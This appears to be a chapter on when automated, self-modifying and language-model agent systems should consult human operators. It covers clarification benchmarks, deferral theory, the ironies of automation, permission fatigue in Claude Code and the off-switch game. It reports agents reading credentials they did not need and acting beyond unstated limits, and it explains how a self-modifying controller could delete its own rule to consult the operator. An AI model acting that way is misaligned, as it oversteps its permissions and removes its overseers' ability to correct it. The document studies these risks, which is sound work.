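In one experiment, Ren and colleagues compared two methods on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences but had been told only some of them. The comparison method adds up the model's probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until they pass a fixed total. The researchers set that total so that both methods planned equally well, then ran 50 trials of each.

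| | KnowNo | Fixed total | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps on which the robot asked | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials in which it asked at least once | 92% | 100% | 0% |

Across all experiments, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the alternatives. It still needed help often because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

The guarantee depends on new scenarios coming from the same distribution as the examples. If all 400 examples came from a tank of plain water, the guarantee doesn't cover the day of the chemical. A system that rewrites its own planner also changes the scores, so it would have to recalibrate after each revision. Ren and colleagues add that the text must describe every relevant object, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action, and the person must answer faithfully.

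Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee applies only on average. A robot with an 85 per cent target could fail every time in a situation that makes up a tenth of its work. Option E covers actions the language model didn't list, but the model has to judge from the text whether E is likely. If the text doesn't mention the chemical, heating to 70 degrees will look like the obvious choice.

### Notice, assess, guide

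In the early 2000s, Michael Anderson, Donald Perlis and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a general routine called the metacognitive loop. The system attaches expectations to its actions and to its own operation. It detects when an expectation fails, assesses what could be wrong and how it could respond, and carries out one of the possible responses.

Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, give two examples of machines that needed such a loop. A driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race run by the US military's research agency, kept trying to drive through a fence that it couldn't see. Even without knowing what a fence was, the vehicle could have noticed that it wasn't moving forward. A satellite obeyed a command to turn away from Earth, and because nobody had told it to turn back, it could no longer receive commands.

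In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) tested the idea on programs that learned to collect rewards on a grid of 64 squares. Two squares held rewards, and each program learned by trial and error which way to move from each square. After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards. They tried 22 changes, with 20 runs of each, and measured the program's reward afterwards as a fraction of the best possible.

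The standard learner, which kept learning but had no loop, scored 0.530. A simple loop scored 0.545. After three unexpected rewards in a row, it discarded everything the program had learned. A more elaborate loop scored 0.567. It assessed how serious the change was, then started again if the change was serious or explored more for a while if it was milder.

The average gain was modest because the loop helped mainly after large changes. After small ones, the simple loop did slightly worse than no loop at all, since it discarded a policy that was still nearly right. A version that monitored more signals reacted sooner to large changes but also overreacted to minor problems, and sometimes discarded three or four policies in one run. According to Anderson and colleagues, a loop improves performance only when the number of real problems it detects, multiplied by the average benefit of responding,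 exceeds the number of false alarms multiplied by their average harm.

The loops were also slow to detect some changes. If the penalty on a square turned into a reward, the learner seldom detected the change, because it had learned to avoid that square.

None of these learners could ask for help, so the experiments tested only self-repair. Asking is still part of the loop. When a system can't work out what is wrong, it can try things at random, give up and do something else, or move to a safe state and call for help. Anderson and colleagues argue that even this last response, without any diagnosis, would be a significant improvement on existing systems.

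They did add the ability to ask questions to a program that took conversational instructions about trains. Told to "send the Metro to Boston", the original version replied only that it couldn't process the request. The new version recognised that "Metro" wasn't in its vocabulary and asked what it meant. When the user explained that it was another word for "Metroliner", the program sent the train. The question was easy to formulate because the unknown word was in the instruction. The chemical in the tank provides no such cue, and on Sunday the temperature matches every expectation.

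### How often language-model agents ask

A language model has an advantage over these older programs because it was trained on text about chemicals as well as temperatures and can generate questions about either. Several groups have measured whether agents built on such models use this ability when a task lacks information they need.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder, and removed different kinds of information from the instructions. It tested five language models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). With full instructions, agents completed the task within the rules in 76.5 per cent of runs.

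| What the instructions left out | Agent asked | Agent completed the task | Agent completed it within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| A constraint, such as which files are off limits | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0% |

The missing constraint is the closest parallel to the chemical's limit of 60 degrees. An agent that lacks a goal or the right data usually gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but a missing constraint doesn't interrupt its work. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because Huang and colleagues judged them by rules that the instructions no longer contained. But in some runs the agents read secret credentials that the task didn't require, which should have prompted a question.

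Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the full instructions. The success rate rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the instructions lacked a goal, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when they lacked a constraint, because the agents seldom asked questions in those runs.

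Uncertainty about what to act on leads coding agents to ask more questions than danger does. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the purpose, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or more than they should have in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the agent.

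The agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds 67.9 per cent of the time when the target was uniquely named, but 8.6 per cent of the time when the description was vaguest and fitted several objects. The agents asked more often as the target became less clear. But they were almost as willing to act when a mistake would damage a shared live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would do little harm (65.5 per cent). Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three folders to delete, while high stakes indicate danger without identifying a missing fact.

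The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in only 10.5 per cent in another harness, OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking a more obvious option.

Test conditions can change the rates even more. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from office tasks in a simulated company and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 87 per cent of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79 and Gemini 3 Flash in 32. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports rates of 52, 23 and 0 per cent for the same three models in a separate experiment with tasks from the same simulated company. A single figure for how often a model asks means little without the details of the test. In the second experiment, the agents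 that asked first did so about halfway through their work on average, which might be too late on a physical plant.

Asking for missing information helps when somebody answers. Pu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on one set of tool-using tasks that they had chosen because the agents could do them. It succeeded on all of the tasks with full instructions, on 47 per cent when information was missing, and on 78 per cent when information was missing but it could ask for it.

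Instructions affect how often a model asks questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 trials when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive.

Training can have a more lasting effect. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour, to teach both when to ask and what to ask, and reports that the trained models completed more tasks in shorter conversations. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains these two skills separately for questions about images. One part of the system learns from labelled examples whether to answer or ask. Another learns to write the clarifying question and is rewarded for including words that match the missing information, such as "country" when the answer depends on local customs.

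In this kind of training, researchers choose in advance which fact to hide, and the model learns to ask for facts like it. This could well teach an agent to ask about file permissions, or even temperature limits. It is less clear that it would help with a kind of fact the researchers hadn't thought of.

### An error the system has no concept for

The tank's program has no concept of a chemical. That suggests a general argument against expecting it to flag the problem:

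1. To report an error, a system has to represent it.
2. The program can represent temperatures, commands and times, but not chemicals.
3. So it can't report that the water is too hot for the chemical.

The conclusion is correct, but it rules out only one way of describing the problem. Suppose the chemical releases heat as it breaks down, enough to warm the tank by an extra 10 degrees an hour. The next reading will be about a degree above the prediction. The program can then report that something its model doesn't account for is adding heat above 60 degrees. Even without identifying the cause, that report is enough to start a conversation with an operator who knows about the chemical.

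Anderson and Perlis make a similar point about language. A system can treat an unfamiliar expression as an object, record that its meaning is unknown, and ask for it. Likewise, a system whose data have ruled out every candidate controller can infer that one of its premises is false, even if it can't identify which one.

This reply works only if the error affects the system's measurements early enough. In the example, the extra heat appears only once the chemical has started to break down. If the chemical loses its strength without releasing heat, the readings are the same as for plain water, so any program that works only from those readings will respond the same way whether or not the chemical is there.

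The program could still reveal the problem by stating its assumptions before it acts. On Sunday morning it might display, "Heating to 70 degrees at 10:00. This assumes that the contents are safe up to 75 degrees." A worker who knows about the chemical would see the conflict at once. The program only has to state the limit its plan depends on, so it needs no concept of a chemical.

Deciding which assumptions to state is difficult. The plan also assumes that nobody has drained the tank, that the floor can bear its weight and many other things, and an operator would soon stop reading a full list. As Smith found with his self-inspecting language, a program often doesn't contain the reasons behind its design, so someone has to write the important assumptions down. Good candidates are limits that would do lasting harm if broken, especially if people can change the conditions behind them without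 the system detecting it.

### What to tell the operator

When the system does detect a problem, the operator needs enough information to investigate it. Return to the tank with a reading of 20 degrees, a target of 30 and a heater command of 80. Either a cooling coil is on or the thermometer reads 20 degrees too low, and no experiment with the heater can tell which. A useful report could look like this:

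| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| What the system observed | "Since 14:10 the thermometer has read 20 degrees with the heater at 80. The model predicts 40." |
| Which assumption is in doubt | "Either something is cooling the water, or the thermometer reads about 20 degrees too low. There may be another cause." |
| What it tried | "Raising the command by 10 for six minutes raised the reading by half a degree, as predicted. The heater appears to be working normally." |
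| What would settle it | "Please measure the water with a second thermometer. About 20 degrees means that something is cooling it. About 40 means that the fixed thermometer is faulty." |
| How long there is | "The next batch needs water at 30 degrees by 16:00. Correcting the temperature could take 45 minutes, so please answer by 15:15." |
| What the system is doing meanwhile | "Holding the heater at 80 and making no changes to the gains. If there is no answer by 15:15, the heater will switch off." |

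The observation should come directly from the recorded data. In the greenhouse experiment described earlier, a language model cited "historical data" that its query had failed to return. If a language model writes the report, the software should insert the readings itself, so that the operator can check the explanation against them.

Listing the possible causes makes the report easier to act on, but it could also keep the operator from looking for others. The phrase "there may be another cause" has the same purpose as KnowNo's option E. Saying what the system has tried saves the operator from repeating it, and here the result also rules out limescale, which would have halved the response to the extra heat.

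The request is for one measurement, with an explanation of what each result would mean. Agents often ask worse questions. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the agents' questions, and the most common fault was combining several questions in one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes choosing between possible questions by how far the answer to each shifts the model's probability towards what the user wants. The same idea applies to diagnosing faults. If the coil and the thermometer are equally likely causes, a reading from a second thermometer should raise the probability of the true cause from 50 per cent to nearly 100, while asking whether the lid is on would leave it at 50.

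A report should give the deadline and the interim action together, because the time available depends on what the system does while it waits. With the command held at 80, the water stays at 20 degrees if the coil is on and at 40 if the thermometer is faulty, so the operator has until 15:15 to find out which. If the controller kept adapting to close the gap and the thermometer were faulty, the water would be heating towards 50 degrees before the operator had read the message.

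## When asking the operator is worth it

A question takes up the operator's time, and the plant may have to wait for the answer, so a system that asked whenever it was uncertain would be of little use. But never asking might ruin a batch that a call to the operator could have saved. If its estimates are reasonable, the system can weigh the operator's time and the delay against the damage that asking might prevent.

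### Comparing the costs

In the Sunday cleaning cycle, the program heats the tank to 70 degrees. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that the tank holds a batch that the heat would ruin, at a cost of 100,000 euros. If the program heats the tank without asking, the expected loss (the average over many such Sundays) is 3,000 euros.

Interrupting the operator costs, say, 200 euros, and the delay costs another 500. The operator may also answer wrongly. If 1 per cent of cycles still end in a ruined batch after the program asks, that adds an expected 1,000 euros. The total expected cost of asking is 1,700 euros, so the program should ask.

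In symbols, asking is worthwhile when

pL > c + d + qL

where L is the possible loss, p is its probability if the system acts alone, q is its probability if the system asks, c is the cost of the interruption and d is the cost of the delay.

If q is 3 per cent instead of 1, asking costs 3,700 euros and the program shouldn't do it. The operator's answers then prevent no losses on balance, so the 700 euros for interruption and delay are wasted. Asking is worth it only when q is below 2.3 per cent.

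The program should compare asking with the best thing it can do by itself, which may be to wait rather than heat the tank. If skipping one week's cleaning costs 400 euros, skipping it is better than either heating or phoning the operator.

The rule fails when the system misjudges its own risk. Suppose the program estimates the chance of a ruined batch at 0.5 per cent when it is really 3 per cent. It calculates an expected loss of 500 euros from acting alone. Asking would cost 700 euros even if the operator never erred, so the program acts without asking. The real expected loss is 3,000 euros, 1,300 more than the cost of asking the operator who errs 1 per cent of the time. The more the program underestimates its risk, the less likely it is to consult someone who could correct the estimate.

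Correcting such an estimate through experience is slow and expensive, because the error shows up only when batches are ruined. A designer can reduce the problem by requiring the program to ask the operator before certain actions, whatever risk it calculates. The program could also ask about a random sample of the decisions it rates as safe, which would reveal some of its mistakes before they caused a loss.

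### Rejecting and deferring

Engineers who designed machines to read printed characters faced a similar choice in the 1950s. A machine could guess at a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow (1957) assigned a loss to each error, rejection and correct reading, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best balance between errors and rejections. Under Chow's rule, if an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. On the tank, asking costs 1,700 euros and a ruined batch costs 100,000, so c is 0.017. The program should heat the tank without asking only if it is more than 98.3 per cent sure that the heat will do no harm.

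The tank's program doesn't need an exact probability to decide whether to ask the operator. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a machine with a c of 0.2, which needs only to determine whether the probability is above 0.8. Whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. The tank's program could estimate a 3 per cent risk as 10 per cent and still make the right choice, but it would make the wrong one if it estimated the risk as 0.5 per cent.

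According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. On the tank, the program might ask more readily about high temperatures, where it has less experience, than about ordinary ones.

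Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every rejection, as if the person who takes over were equally good at every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with a model of the person's errors and called the method learning to defer. They give the example of a program that looks for skin cancer and is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide itself. They also prove that the fixed-penalty method is the special case in which the person's expected loss is constant.

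Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a program minimises errors by deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program's best answer. They trained a single network to classify photographs into ten classes and to decide when to defer. The expert was a simulated annotator whose answers followed the pattern of labels people had given the same pictures.

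| Arrangement | Share of images the program classified | Accuracy on those images | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator alone | 0% | – | 95.2% |
| Separate confidence estimates for the program and the annotator | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| One network that learns both tasks | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

Using the single network gave higher accuracy than the annotator alone, although it automated only half of the work. Using the separate estimates automated far more of the work but did not improve accuracy. The figures also imply that the annotator was right on only about 93 per cent of the images the single network passed on, since the network had kept the easier ones.

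A program can learn to defer to an expert without learning why the expert does better. Mozannar and Sontag describe a group of cases that the program could not learn to classify from any amount of data, because it never receives information that the expert uses. It can still learn from past decisions that the expert is right about such cases, if it can recognise them. If the tank's program had the delivery schedule, it might learn that operators make better decisions on the weekend after a delivery. Without the schedule or some other clue, it could not distinguish the weekends with the chemical from any others, and could only ask every Sunday or not at all.

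The method also reduces only the losses its designers count. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the program alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when separate confidence estimates decided which of them should answer.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later work that extends deferral to several experts. This would suit a factory, where an operator may know about the lid, a technician about the heating element and a chemist about the tank's contents.

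### Permission to act alone

A system can also learn when to ask from how people respond to it as it works. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) proposes a planner that chooses both an action and a level of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person performs the action. At the next, the system needs approval before it acts. Above that, it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at the highest level it acts unsupervised. The planner counts the human effort each level requires as a penalty and looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty. It estimates from experience how often people will approve, refuse or override each action.

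The system must get a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy that it hasn't had for a particular action. Basich and colleagues call this restriction gated exploration.

The planner was tested on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. The table shows how the robot carried out its actions as it repeated one delivery.

| Who was involved | At the start | After 25 deliveries | After 100 deliveries | After 150 deliveries |
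|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot acted alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| The robot acted while a person supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| The robot asked for approval first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| A person performed the action | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

The robot needed about 275 human responses to reach this point, most of them early on. It learned which obstacles it should always leave to a person and stopped asking about the rest.

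The proof that the system will settle on the right levels assumes that people respond consistently and that the robot's abilities stay the same. The second assumption may not hold for a system that rewrites its own algorithm. Permission that an operator gave after watching the old algorithm for a year is weak evidence about the new one, so a cautious designer would return the system to a lower level of autonomy after each substantial revision.

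Basich and colleagues also describe a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell the two kinds apart. If a person consistently approves only the push doors, the robot will find no pattern in the answers. It will settle at a low level of autonomy and keep asking for help, which is safe but tiresome for the person. It would do better to ask what distinguishes the doors. Basich and colleagues leave it to future work to use human feedback to find features missing from the system's model.

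### Modelling the operator

Whether a person should step in also depends on that person's current state. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, distinguish three ways people can help self-adaptive software: supplying observations, helping to make decisions, and carrying out changes. The study concentrates on the third and describes the operator by opportunity (whether someone is on site and free), willingness (which falls with stress) and capability (which rises with training).

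Their example is a system that collects data from wind and solar plants and needs more computing capacity when new devices join the network. Software can add a processing node quickly, but it can connect only the new devices to the node. An operator takes longer but can redistribute all the devices, which gives almost twice the improvement in performance.

The model multiplies willingness by capability to get the operator's chance of success. An operator with a training level of 0.7 and a stress level of 2 out of 10 has a 56 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.8). At a training level of 0.3, the chance is only 10 per cent even without stress, because the model penalises poor training heavily. If the operator hasn't succeeded after 50 seconds, the software adds the node itself.

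Calling the operator was the better choice in about 45 per cent of the situations that Cámara and colleagues modelled, but never when the training level was below 0.4. On their measure of usefulness, choosing by situation scored 118.2 on average, compared with 114.7 for always calling the operator and 112.8 for never doing so. These figures come from a mathematical analysis without real operators, and they depend on the assumed effects of stress and training. The model's structure is still useful because it treats q in the cost rule as something the system has to estimate each time, rather than as a constant. In a later chapter, *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Garlan and colleagues argue that operators' involvement should itself adapt to their training, attention and ability.

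### Information, judgement and permission

In *If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?*, Elkhatib and Elhabbash (2021) list several things that self-adapting software still needs people for. The software may not know some relevant facts, such as that there is a strike at the factory. It can't measure some values, and some decisions, such as pronouncing a patient dead, are too grave to leave to it. People also need to check regularly that the system's goals are still the right ones. The system would need to ask the operator different kinds of questions about these matters.

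| Request | Example on the tank | What a good answer requires | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "What is in the tank?" | Someone who has looked, or a reliable record | Choose an action that is acceptable whatever the answer would have been |
| Judgement | "Should we run at reduced output until Friday, or stop now and clean the heater?" | Someone who understands the plant and the owners' priorities | Choose the option that is easier to reverse |
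| Permission | "May the program replace its control rule?" | Someone who has the authority and understands the change | Keep the old rule |

The cost rule works well for information, where an answer is either right or wrong. It works less well for judgement, because the operator's preferences help determine what counts as a loss. Permission depends on authority, so a program that is 99.9 per cent sure the operator would agree to a change still doesn't have permission to make it. Owners can use the cost rule to decide which changes should need permission, but they have to do so before the program acts.

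An operator's answer to a factual question doesn't give the program permission to act. If the program asks whether the tank contains only water and the operator says yes, the program has information about the tank but not authorisation to run a new control rule there.

### Before, during or after a revision

Suppose the program has written a new rule with a 10 per cent chance of being worse than the old one. If a worse rule would waste 5 euros of electricity an hour, and the program can restore the old rule after a day, a bad revision costs 120 euros. The expected loss is 12 euros, far less than the cost of a phone call, so the program can try the rule and report the result the next morning, provided the owners have allowed such changes. If a worse rule would ruin a 100,000-euro batch, the expected loss is 10,000 euros and the program should ask first.

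Asking before a revision leaves the most options open, but the operator has only a proposal and some test results to go on. Asking during a trial adds evidence from the real plant, but the plant may not be able to wait for an answer. In Basich and colleagues' second simulation, a car had to enter the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. It could stop and ask before it pulled out. Once it was in the other lane, it could no longer safely stop and wait for an answer, so it needed a person who was already watching and could take over. A designer should therefore look for the last point at which the system can safely wait, and have it ask before then.

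The operator has the most evidence after a revision, but can act on it only if the system has kept the old rule and the new rule has done no lasting harm. Keeping a trusted controller in reserve makes it safer to wait until then to ask.

Silence should never count as permission to change the rule. If nobody answers the request, the system should keep the old rule. If the old rule has become dangerous, the system should take a safe action that people have approved in advance, such as switching off the heater.

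How long the system should wait for an operator depends on the plant. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concludes that if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

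### Whether the operator can answer

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about how automation affects the people who are supposed to step in when it fails. She observed that a designer may automate a plant because operators are unreliable, but still leave them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest ones.

Operators also lose the skills they need for those tasks. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become inexperienced again. On taking over, they may not be able to tell whether the plant is behaving strangely or they have misjudged their own action. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill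 than normal operation.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who is asked a sudden question has not had that time to prepare.

Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so having operators watch the screen all day isn't a solution. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

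Bainbridge's most serious objection is that owners install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer uses more factors than the operator can, and works faster, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. The problem is worse when the controller has just rewritten its own rule, because the operator's experience is with the old one.

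*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews three fields that depend on technology and finds that the ironies remain, even though the technology has become faster and more reliable since 1983.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic with two copilots at the controls. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. According to the French air-accident investigators' *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), at 2:10:05 ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections.

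The copilots' control inputs then destabilised the aircraft. They didn't connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, or recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, in which the wings lose lift. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that neither copilot had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, and that the aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft had already stalled. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

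The autopilot correctly stopped relying on contradictory speed readings. Handing over was reasonable by Chow's rule, which depends only on the machine's confidence. But the cost rule also includes q, the chance of a loss after the handover, which was high here because the copilots had little relevant practice and no time to prepare. The abrupt handover was only one cause; BEA also lists the pilots' inputs and their failure to diagnose the stall. As with the warning signs on X-15-3, the information was available, but the people who needed it didn't put it together.

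### Too many questions

A question can pass the cost test on its own and still not be worth asking, because each question makes operators a little less likely to give the next one proper attention. This means that q rises with the number of questions. If each of a factory's 1,000 control loops asks one unnecessary question a month, the operators will get about 33 a day.

Faults also tend to set off many alarms at once. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators rather than help them. In 1994, at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. That is one every two and a half seconds, which is too little time to investigate a problem. A self-modifying controller would add to the alarms if it sent a separate message about each odd reading, but it could reduce them by grouping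 the readings by probable cause.

Newer evidence comes from AI agents that write and run code, many of which ask for permission before each command. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of these requests, according to an early Anthropic figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't in itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

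Anthropic therefore had a research company test 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

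If the tank's operator caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous cleaning cycles, asking wouldn't be worthwhile. The chance of a ruined batch would fall from 3 per cent to about 2.6, but the interruption and delay would cost 700 euros. Asking would therefore cost about 3,300 euros in total, compared with 3,000 for acting alone. The operator would have to catch at least 23 per cent of the dangerous cycles to make asking worthwhile.

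The test has limits. Anthropic published it to support a change to its own product, in which the automated check replaces most permission requests. The participants worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. They also had no special knowledge of the code and saw the same text as the automated check, like an operator who sees only the controller's display. In that position, they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. The result is strong evidence against asking people to approve routine steps, but little evidence about whether to ask them for facts that only they know.

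People who get too many requests also find ways to stop them. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though the system does not resist it. Constant requests for approval, which are meant to keep people in control, can cause this.

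### Getting better answers

The simplest improvement is to ask less often. Claude Code's new automated check lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones. When a command is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each action. In a sample of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 per cent with manual approval. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it for different kinds of work.

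People also seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests to run individual commands. Some of the difference must be because plans leave more room for disagreement. Even so, an operator is more likely to think about one clear proposal to replace a control rule than about 200 requests to change a number in it.

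The wording of a question can also help. "Approve heating to 70 degrees?" encourages the operator to say yes without getting up to check, while "What is in the tank?" is harder to answer without looking or checking a record. When the system needs a fact, it should ask for that fact and work out itself what follows from the answer.

*Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) studies how a system can prepare operators before it gives them a task. In the tank example, a message at 14:30 might warn the operator that the readings look odd and that a manual measurement may be necessary within the hour. This gives the operator time to finish another job and look at the recent readings, but operators would come to ignore such warnings if a measurement was rarely needed.

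Bainbridge recommends that operators stay in practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or by using a simulator where that isn't practical. Training should cover general strategies for unfamiliar problems, because operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice in normal work. After the Air France accident, BEA also made recommendations on pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design.

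Bainbridge also recommends that automatic systems "fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too large to control, as the tank's controller hid the missing lid. It should therefore report unusual effort, such as a heater command that has risen from 60 to 90 while the temperature has stayed at 30, as well as unusual results. She adds that if operators have to check the controller's decisions in detail, it should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when a less transparent method would work better.

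A system that relies on the cost rule also needs an estimate of how good its operator's answers are. Test questions with known answers, like the altered commands in Anthropic's study, would provide one. Bainbridge warns that if designers fake computer failures to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting the system. Occasional tests that the operators have agreed to in advance would carry less of that risk, and would also show when there were too many questions for anyone to answer properly.

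## Whether a self-modifying system would keep asking

A rule that requires the system to consult its operator helps only as long as the system follows it. The rule is part of the software, so a system that can rewrite all of its software can also rewrite or delete the rule.

A self-modifying system could stop asking without trying to escape supervision. Suppose the tank's program must ask what is in the tank before each Sunday cleaning, and asking costs 700 euros in interruption and delay. The program tries a version without the rule for ten Sundays. As before, there is a 3 per cent chance each week that the heat would ruin a 100,000-euro batch, so the rule is worth its cost in the long run. But about 74 per cent of such trials would end with no ruined batch and a saving of 7,000 euros. A program that keeps whichever version scores better would therefore usually delete the rule.

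### The off-switch game

Whether a system has a reason of its own to keep asking depends on its goal and its beliefs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is.

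In the tank example, suppose the action is adopting a new control rule. This is worth +10 if the rule suits the owners and −20 if it doesn't, and the program assigns a probability of 0.7 to the rule suiting them. Switching off is worth 0. Adopting the rule without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A perfect operator would approve a good rule and stop a bad one, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

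Now suppose the operator gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, whether the rule is good or bad. Asking is then worth

7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. When the program is this uncertain, even a poor adviser is worth consulting. The limit falls quickly as the program becomes more confident:

| Program's confidence that the rule is good | Value of acting alone | Value of asking a perfect operator | Asking is better if the operator errs less than |
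|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

As with the Sunday cleaning, a program that misjudges its own risk may not ask the operator when it should. If the operator errs 20 per cent of the time, a program that is 95 per cent confident will act alone. But if the true probability that it is right is still 70 per cent, acting alone is worth 1, while asking is worth 4.4.

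Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting for the human is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

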